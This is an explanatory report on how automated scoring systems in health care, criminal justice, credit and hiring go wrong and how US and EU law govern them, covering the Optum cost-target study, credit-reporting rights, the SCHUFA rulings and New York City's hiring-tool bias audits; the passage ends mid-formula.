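# Ratings and Accountability Rules for Automated Scoring Systems

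## What automated scoring is and how it can be governed

Automated scoring is the use of software to turn data about a person into a number or rank that informs a decision about them. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) dates the three-digit credit score to 1956, when the firm now known as FICO began offering it to banks as a predictor of default. Employers now score job applicants, courts score defendants awaiting trial, and hospitals score patients. Many of these scores inform consequential decisions, meaning decisions about whether a person gets something such as credit, work, housing, insurance or public benefits, and on what terms.

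A scoring system's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or inform decisions about people. A hospital that buys software from a vendor is only a deployer, while a social media company that writes its own software to spot users at risk of suicide is both.

### How a score is made

Most modern scores are predictions, and producing one takes six steps. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the rare chance to follow all six in a commercial product that US health systems use to pick patients for programmes of extra care.

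1. Choose an outcome to predict. The hospitals wanted to know which patients would need the most care. Need is hard to measure, so the developer put a recorded quantity in its place: each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This stand-in is the model's target, or label.
2. Collect data. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, with age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer left race out.
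3. Fit a model. A learning procedure runs through past patients, whose later costs are already on record, and finds which combinations of inputs went with high costs.
4. Output a number. A second procedure applies those rules to a new patient and returns a risk score.
5. Set a cut-off. The hospital in the study had two. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's own doctor.
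6. Act on it. The doctor looked at the patient's records and considered enrolment, which brought extra attention from trained staff.

The complexity is in step 3. Krafft, Zweig and König point out in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* that the scoring procedure in step 4 is usually simple because it only applies what the learning procedure found. Older "expert systems" have no step 3 because people write the rules by hand.

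Step 1 gets too little attention. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future, and examined eight closely. Five of the eight show how much the target can differ from what the deployer cares about.

| System | What the deployer wants to know | What the software predicts | Decision |
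|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whether to interview or hire |
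| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Whether to offer extra care |

ImpactPro, from the company Optum, is the product in the *Science* study.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Problems can arise at any step of automated scoring. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces them from the choice of measurements through evaluation to deployment. The kinds of fault that matter most for regulation are wrong data, the wrong target, unequal errors and careless use of the output.

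Data can be wrong because a record contains a mistake, or because the model was built on data from people unlike those it scores. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending in some places that adopted the tool was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds led to the detention of too many people. Inputs can also be irrelevant. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a video-interview tool that gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

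A wrong target is harder to spot, since the model may predict it very well. For example, courts care about crime, but the data record arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding more information about each person can make this problem worse. Suppose the residents of one district commit slightly fewer crimes than otherwise similar people, but police patrol the district heavily and arrest them more often. Including the district as an input then makes a model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime.

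Errors can also fall unequally on different groups. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders flagged as high risk) nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Yet COMPAS met another standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same chance of re-arrest in either group. When re-arrest is more common in one group, calibration conflicts with equal false positive rates. For example, a tool might be used on two groups of 100 people, with a "high risk" label that means a 60% chance of re-arrest in both groups and a "low risk" label that means 10%. If police re-arrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, the tool must have flagged 80 people in A and 20 in B. It therefore flagged 32 of the 50 people in A who were not re-arrested (64%), but 8 of the 80 such people in B (10%).

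Finally, people can misuse a sound score or trust a bad one. When Kentucky introduced pretrial risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan cites, this was because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities. Choosing a cut-off is also difficult, because no model can determine how much risk justifies jail. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain.

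Hundreds of US hospitals adopted an automated score for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, the score missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not noticed how often the score was wrong because they see alerts one patient at a time.

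### The health-cost study

The product that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is the clearest case of a wrong target. They had the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Write R for a patient's risk score, C for the costs that followed and H for illness, counted as the number of active chronic conditions. If the score is fair in the sense of calibration, Black and White patients with the same R should have the same average outcome. For cost, they nearly did:

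E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. For illness, the equality broke down:

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker on measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These gaps arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understates how ill Black patients are. The reasons for their lower costs probably include poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

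Two results from the study are often confused, one from a simulated swap and the other from newly trained models. To measure the size of the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap involved no new target, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to replacing cost with a better measure of need. The researchers tested new targets separately, by training new models on the hospital's own data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Switching from total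 cost to chronic conditions thus nearly doubled the share, a big effect but far smaller than that of the swap, which used patients' actual illnesses in a year that a model can only forecast. The chronic-conditions model was also somewhat worse at predicting spending, since the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much besides cost to select patients. The study's own figures weaken that reply, at least for this hospital, because they show that doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would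 have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

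### Testing by regulators, challenge by individuals

Five years before the *Science* study, Citron and Pasquale argued that scoring systems have power over people's lives similar to a government's, and that the values of due process should therefore govern them. Their main evidence came from credit scoring. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus, which suggests that much of the result is arbitrary.

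Their proposal divides scoring into four stages. While a firm gathers data, people should be able to inspect it, correct it and learn its source. The calculation should be public by default, with closed expert review where a trade secret deserves protection. When a firm sends a score to a decision-maker, it should tell the person who was scored. Systems used to inform decisions in employment, insurance or health care should be licensed and audited.

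Citron and Pasquale wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to test scoring systems by examining their datasets, source code and programmers' notes and running invented cases through the software. The agency would then publish what it found about bias and arbitrary results. Individuals would be able to challenge their scores with the help of an audit trail that records how the system reached each one. A what-if tool would show them how, for instance, paying a bill late would change their score. Canada's immigration service already let would-be migrants try out such scenarios against its points system.

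The standard objection to disclosing how a score works is that people will game it once they understand it. Citron and Pasquale partly agree. If borrowers knew that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, they write, desperate ones would arrange to have four. But they argue that most signals of creditworthiness are hard to fake, and that the risk of gaming is no reason to deny access to a regulator who can be bound to confidentiality.

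The health case suggests that the proposal needs both halves. A patient who challenged her own score would have found an accurate forecast of her costs, and only a comparison across thousands of patients exposed the fault. But a regulator who compares averages will not find the one file that contains someone else's debts. Testing may also require less access than Citron and Pasquale supposed. Members of the health-study team argue in Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* that an auditor needs only the scores and data on the outcome that matters, not the code. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that identified the least biased of the three health targets from the records of 1,024 patients.

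### Rating schemes and accountability mechanisms

There are two kinds of response to these problems. The first, a rating scheme, gives a scoring system, an AI model or its maker a published level, grade or label. Ratings are most useful before a system is used, when a hospital is choosing between products or a regulator is deciding how much proof to ask of a developer. A poor rating might later help persuade a court that a deployer ignored a warning. Ratings are least useful to the people being scored, since patients do not choose their hospital's software.

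An accountability mechanism is a duty to inform people about a system, explain it, test it or answer for it, which someone can demand and which carries a consequence if it isn't met. A regulator may require tests before use. After a decision goes against someone, that person can ask for reasons or an appeal, the regulator can investigate, and a court can award damages. Buyers can also create duties through contracts, and Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies to include access to documentation, incident reports and independent testing in theirs. Ratings and accountability mechanisms are combined when a rating decides which duties apply, as in the scheme of Krafft and colleagues, who match the strictness of the rules to the risk of each use.

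A rating needs an agreed measure. The health algorithm would have earned a high grade if judged on cost but a low one if judged on illness. Everyone knows that a toaster should not catch fire, as the Brookings article observes, but regulators have no such shared test for algorithms. A suitable measure can be hard to find. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision software before use, requires a measure of need that is independent of the model's target, defensible to a clinician and available from outside the model's own data. If no measure qualifies, the framework treats the fairness result as information only, with no pass or fail. This is honest, but a buyer cannot use the result to rank two products. Agreeing on a convenient measure is also risky. Sellers of hiring software advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no seller that has let outsiders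 test whether its product predicts job performance.

Accountability depends on someone being able to enforce it. Citron and Pasquale found few lawsuits over discrimination in credit scoring and explained that suing usually costs more than the claim is worth. Deployers have little reason to offer explanations and appeals voluntarily, because both take staff time, and saving staff time was much of the reason to automate. Even the repair of the health algorithm began as an unpaid collaboration between the manufacturer and the academics who had exposed the problem.

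Accountability rules include US credit law, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools (which test whether results differ between groups such as sexes or races), and notice and appeal rules in Colorado and California. Scoring went wrong in use with Dutch welfare fraud scores and with Uber's automated driver deactivations, which led to an €825 million fine. Canada and the European Union sort scoring systems by risk level, and other schemes give letter grades to algorithms or AI developers. Questions about what to measure, who may audit and who pays also arise in safety evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

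## Credit scores: rights to notice, correction and explanation

Credit is the oldest regulated use of automated scoring. The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974. The FCRA governs consumer reporting agencies, which collect information about people and sell reports to lenders, insurers and employers. The best known are the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give reasons when they turn someone down. The European Union regulates credit scores mainly through its general data protection law, which has a rule on all automated decisions.

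### What a refused applicant can demand in the United States

The FCRA's notice duties begin when a lender refuses someone credit wholly or partly because of a consumer report. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the lender must tell the applicant about the refusal, the credit score it used, the range of possible scores, the main factors that lowered the score, and the bureau that supplied the report. The lender must also explain that the applicant has 60 days to get a free copy of the report and can dispute anything in it. People who get a loan on materially worse terms because of their report are owed a similar notice, since they might not otherwise realize that the report had cost them money.

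The lender must also tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons come from the lender. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, sets out the detailed rules in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of its regulation under the Act. A lender has 30 days to answer a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, even when their connection with repayment is unclear. The official comments give the age of the applicant's car as an example.

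The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she moved too recently. The comments also advise that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. This guidance suits a scorecard that adds up points for ten facts, but four labels reveal much less about a model in which hundreds of inputs interact.

The FCRA also lets people see the information in their file and dispute items in it. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. It must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the item, and delete or correct anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. If the bureau keeps the item, the person can add a short statement to the file.

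Courts are still deciding how thoroughly a credit bureau must investigate disputes. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses Experian of violating the FCRA. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), the allegations include failing to investigate disputes and letting deleted errors back into files. The CFPB also objected that Experian merely sent an automated form to the company that supplied the data and adopted its answer, ignoring other relevant information. The court let the FCRA claims proceed but dismissed a separate unfair-practices claim about the automated forms because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial injury.

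Individuals can sue too. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited the fees and interest back to her. An Illinois federal court refused to dismiss her claim that the three bureaus had failed to reinvestigate reasonably. Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects ‘futility exception’* (2026) describes the dismissal of a New York woman's suit against two bureaus for listing a defaulted student loan that she said someone had opened without her consent. She had not applied for credit because she thought it would be futile. The court held that an error nobody outside the bureau has seen causes no concrete harm. On that reasoning, people who don't apply for credit because of an error in their file have no federal claim for damages until a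 bureau sends the file to someone.

### How often credit files are wrong

The best measurement of errors in credit reports is still the Federal Trade Commission's 2013 study for Congress. The researchers recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores resembled the national distribution, and a trained assistant reviewed 2,968 reports with them. Participants then disputed any errors that might affect their credit standing, and FICO recalculated their scores with the corrections.

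| Outcome | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a potentially important error in at least one report | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier for a car loan | 52 | 5% |

The last row matters most for access to credit. Five percent of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files is about 10 million people. The design may overcount errors, because bureaus must also delete items they can't verify, so a change after a dispute doesn't prove that the original item was false. It may also undercount them, because people seldom dispute errors in their favour and may overlook others.

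In 2015 the commission returned to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed that something in their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up on their disputes. In 2021 the magazine Consumer Reports had nearly 6,000 volunteers check their files, and 34% found at least one mistake. This doesn't establish that accuracy got worse after 2013, because the volunteers were self-selected and many of the mistakes were in personal details such as names and addresses, which may not affect a score.

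### Europe: when a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity and health, in these decisions. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

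Credit bureaus argued that they only calculate scores and that banks make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, made this argument to a woman after a bank refused her a loan. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-634/21.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court read "decision" broadly, partly to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the bank, which does not know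 how SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, calculated it.

The ruling did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as "strongly". SCHUFA responded that most of its clients considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. Applicants can hardly check this, because the evidence is in the bank's lending practice.

A second case, C-203/22, settled much of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her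 how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the what-if tool that Citron and Pasquale proposed in 2014.

A company can no longer withhold information about a credit score simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot replace this weighing with a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

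Changes in Germany have been slower. The Court had expressed serious doubts about whether Germany's existing provision on scoring was a valid legal basis. In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that would have barred scores from using home addresses, names, social network data and payments into and out of bank accounts, but the bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended early. SCHUFA redesigned its product. In 2025 it presented a score based on twelve disclosed criteria and scheduled the launch for early 2026. People can add up the points themselves to get a total between 100 and 999. A points table like this is far easier to explain in the way the Court requires than a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

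A 2023 EU consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. Borrowers can exercise this right against the lender without showing that a bureau's score was decisive.

### One refusal under both legal orders

Suppose Maria applies for a car loan and the lender turns her down. The lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 130 points, and she scored 75. Her file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with a similar name, and she moved last year.

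| Factor | Maria's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 35 | 45 |

In the United States, the lender must identify the principal reasons for its decision, and the CFPB's comments allow more than one method. The lender may look for the factors on which Maria falls furthest below applicants who just passed. Her gaps are then 30 points for payment history, 20 for length of residence and 10 for recent credit applications, so the top two reasons are payment history and length of residence. If the lender instead compares her with all applicants, the gaps are 45, 15 and 20, and recent credit applications replace length of residence as the second reason. Two lenders using the same scorecard could therefore give her different second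 reasons.

Maria needs only the reason "payment history" to know to check her free credit report, where she finds the stranger's debt and disputes it. If the bureau deletes the debt, her payment history score rises to 100 points and her total to 135, and she would pass if she applied again. But the lender doesn't have to tell her the pass mark or the points for each factor, and the FCRA doesn't require it to reopen her old application.

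In Germany, Maria could also correct the debt under the GDPR. If the lender relied heavily on a bureau's score, she could ask the bureau how different data would have changed the result. A useful answer would be that she would have had 135 points without the debt, but only 100 with the debt and a longer time at her address, so she would know which problem to fix first. She could also contest the outcome before a person, who could still refuse her.

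Neither legal system lets Maria have her recent move deleted from her file just because she thinks it is a poor reason to refuse a loan. The information is accurate, and no one can tell from her file alone whether the scorecard gives it the right weight.

### Whether the formula is accurate and fair

A credit score can be wrong even when the credit report behind it is correct. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error caused Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores, and the company has agreed to pay $100 million to settle the resulting class action, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Equifax maintained that the error did not affect the underlying credit reports. If so, consumers who checked their reports would have found nothing to dispute.

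The right to correct a file is also of little use to people with nothing in it. Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, report that about 26 million Americans have no credit history and another 19 million have too little to score. Some lenders try to serve them by using other data, such as university entrance test scores or the hour at which someone applies. Hiller and Jones argue that US law does not address the inferences companies draw from such data. They would regulate credit scoring somewhat like a utility and require firms to show regulators that they had tested for discriminatory effects and could substantiate their inferences.

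Such tests are feasible. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Its measures included AUC and the impact ratio. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable results divided by the highest group's rate. At a ratio of 0.67, a lender that approved 60% of applicants in the highest group would approve about 40% in the other.

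| Model | AUC | Impact ratio for the marginalised group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (logistic regression) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without it | 0.85 |

The simple model disadvantaged the group even though its inputs included no sensitive attributes. Its equal-opportunity difference was −0.165, meaning that among people who would repay, members of the group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to get a favourable result. The neural network was more accurate, but its results were more unequal. Both remedies act during training. Reweighing gives some past applicants more influence so that group membership and repayment are no longer linked in the training data. Adversarial debiasing penalises the model whenever a second model can predict a person's group from its output.

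The debiased model is both more accurate and less unequal than the simple one, so a lender still using a simple scorecard could have improved on both measures by switching. It would have given up accuracy only compared with the unconstrained neural network. However, these results come from one lender, and a higher impact ratio does not make a score fairer in every sense. When default rates differ between groups, bringing approval rates closer together can conflict with calibration.

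Another recent test starts from the errors themselves. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, define each person's error as the distance between the outcome and the predicted probability:

e = |y − p|

One test compares the distribution of a model's prediction errors between groups. If the model gives someone a 20% chance of denial (p = 0.2) and the lender denies the loan (y = 1), the error is 0.8. The test then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference between groups. This avoids a weakness of the impact ratio, which can change when a lender moves its cut-off even if the scores stay the same. On US mortgage data, the test rejected the hypothesis of equal errors for all four types of model examined, none of which used protected traits as inputs. Because the outcome in these data is the lender's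 decision, the result shows that the models predict lenders' decisions unevenly across groups, but it can't show whether the people turned away would have repaid.

Researchers disagree about whether complex models increase disparities. Alcarva's neural network widened the gap, whereas Atif and Giudici found that models built from decision trees combined accuracy with even errors better than logistic regression did. They also cite work by Bono and colleagues on a large British dataset, in which machine learning improved accuracy without systematically worsening fairness. Much of the disparity seems to come from the lending data, so changing the model would not remove it. Hurlin and colleagues, whom Atif and Giudici also review, showed that retraining a model without a suspect input may not restore fairness and can greatly reduce accuracy, partly because correlated inputs take its place.

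A lender can't run any of these tests without knowing which groups people belong to. Yet the rules under ECOA generally forbid US lenders to ask about race outside mortgage lending. Although the ban is meant to prevent discrimination, it makes discrimination in car loans and credit cards harder to detect. The law requires mortgage lenders to collect data on race for monitoring, which is one reason so much American research on fair lending uses mortgage data.

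US law sets one test for the scoring formula itself, which applies when a lender wants to score applicants by age. The lender's system must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which includes validating it by accepted statistical methods and rechecking it periodically. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination could also support challenges to unequal results, though federal agencies have retreated from enforcement against practices that are neutral on their face. In Europe, the AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk and requires the system to be tested and documented.

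### Are scores of job applicants consumer reports?

The FCRA also covers reports used in hiring, where its protections start earlier than in lending. An employer must give the applicant a disclosure and get their permission before obtaining a report. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that an employer that intends to reject someone because of the report must first send them a copy and wait a reasonable time before sending the final notice. This gives the applicant a chance to correct an error while the job is still open.

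Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik want the protections for credit scores to cover AI scores of job applicants. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose software is used by companies such as Microsoft and PayPal to vet candidates, according to Fortune (2026). Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* also relies on two California laws. Their central claim, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), is that Eightfold's "Match Score", which ranks candidates, is a consumer report. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software also attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone has read the application. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Outten & Golden's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* that applicants are not told a report exists and cannot see it or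 dispute errors.

A score for job fit could plausibly count as a consumer report, which can cover a person's character or personal characteristics as well as debts. But a consumer report must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from several sources beyond their applications. Eightfold replies that employers run its software for internal use, and that it does not compile dossiers from third parties or sell reports.

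An older case gives Eightfold some support. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015) covers a ruling in the same federal district about a tool that helped employers find people who had worked with a candidate. LinkedIn's members had supplied that information themselves. The comparison is much weaker if Eightfold adds outside data and its own prediction, as the plaintiffs contend. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance on algorithmic scores that was closer to the plaintiffs' view, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide what AI developers owe applicants, rather than courts applying decades-old reporting laws.

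According to the law firm Jones Walker, the plaintiffs need only show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the score is biased or inaccurate. The firm puts damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which would come to at least $100 million for a class of one million applicants. A victory would let applicants see and dispute the information the software holds about them, but it would not establish whether the Match Score predicts good work.

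The case has moved to federal court in California. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026), and in July it filed a further brief (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as undecided.

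## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers commission bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Employers must publish figures on how a tool's results differ by race and sex, but applicants gain no right to see or correct their own scores. The hope is that applicants will avoid biased tools, and that bad publicity or the fear of a lawsuit will push employers towards fairer ones.

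### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless they meet five conditions.

1. Decide whether the tool is covered. The law applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.
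2. Commission an audit no more than a year before using the tool. The auditor must have had no part in building or using it and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for it.
3. Supply data. The auditor normally works from records of the tool's real use, which several employers may pool. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data" instead.
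4. Publish a summary on the careers page of its website. This gives the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their results, and how many people the audit left out because their race or sex was unknown.
5. Notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer need not offer one.

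The department enforces the law. Its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers early screening as well as final decisions, but not searches of a CV database for people who haven't applied. The department keeps no list of approved auditors and sets no requirements for test data, but it forbids auditors to guess people's race or sex when it is missing from the records.

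Under the Rules of the City of New York, an employer that violates Local Law 144 normally pays $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, but they keep any right to sue for discrimination under other laws.

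An employer can keep using a hiring tool that does poorly in its bias audit. The city requires employers to have the tool audited and to publish the results, but leaves the consequences of a poor result to general discrimination law.

### What the impact ratio measures

If a tool selects people to move forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores people, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above that median.

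selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

scoring rate = people scoring above the sample median ÷ people scored

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its rate by the highest group's rate, as in the tests of credit models. These ratios cover the sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

A low ratio can be a sign of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group. Under the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and New York's law does not set 0.8 as a pass mark.

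Suppose a tool scores 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, and the employer interviews the top tenth.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 500 | 200 | |
| Scored above the median | 270 (54%) | 80 (40%) | 0.74 |
| Interviewed | 62 (12.4%) | 8 (4%) | 0.32 |

The employer would publish 0.74, and the summary would not show that applicants in group A were three times as likely as those in group B to get an interview. If 250 people in group A and 100 in group B had scored above the median, half of each group, the published ratio would be 1.00, even if the top tenth still consisted of 62 people from group A and 8 from group B. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own thresholds. If the vendor's software, rather than the employer's recruiter, had picked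 the 70 interviewees, it would probably count as a selection tool, and the employer would have to publish 0.32.

Small groups cause a different problem, because chance alone can produce a low ratio. In the worked example, if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap as large as 54% against 40% would occur by chance only about once in a thousand samples. With a tenth as many people (27 of 50 and 8 of 20), the ratio would still be 0.74, but a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in ten. The city has set no test of statistical significance to distinguish the two cases.

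A sample audit in the city's own rule shows how much one person's score can change these ratios. The audit covers 168 people whom a tool scored for "culture fit", including four men in the category Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, their ratio would have been 0.67. If the fourth man had also scored above it, their rate would have become the benchmark for everyone else, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their own scores.

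Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. That doesn't allow them to leave out the group of four here, because four people are 2.4% of 168. But in an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is enough for a reliable estimate. A minimum number of people would have made more sense than a minimum percentage.

Applicants also often decline to state their race or sex. In the worked example, suppose that 50 more people had given no group. If they all belonged to group B and all scored below the median, B's rate would be 80 out of 250 and its ratio 0.59. If they all scored above it, the rate would be 130 out of 250 and the ratio 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits, using the formula

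s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

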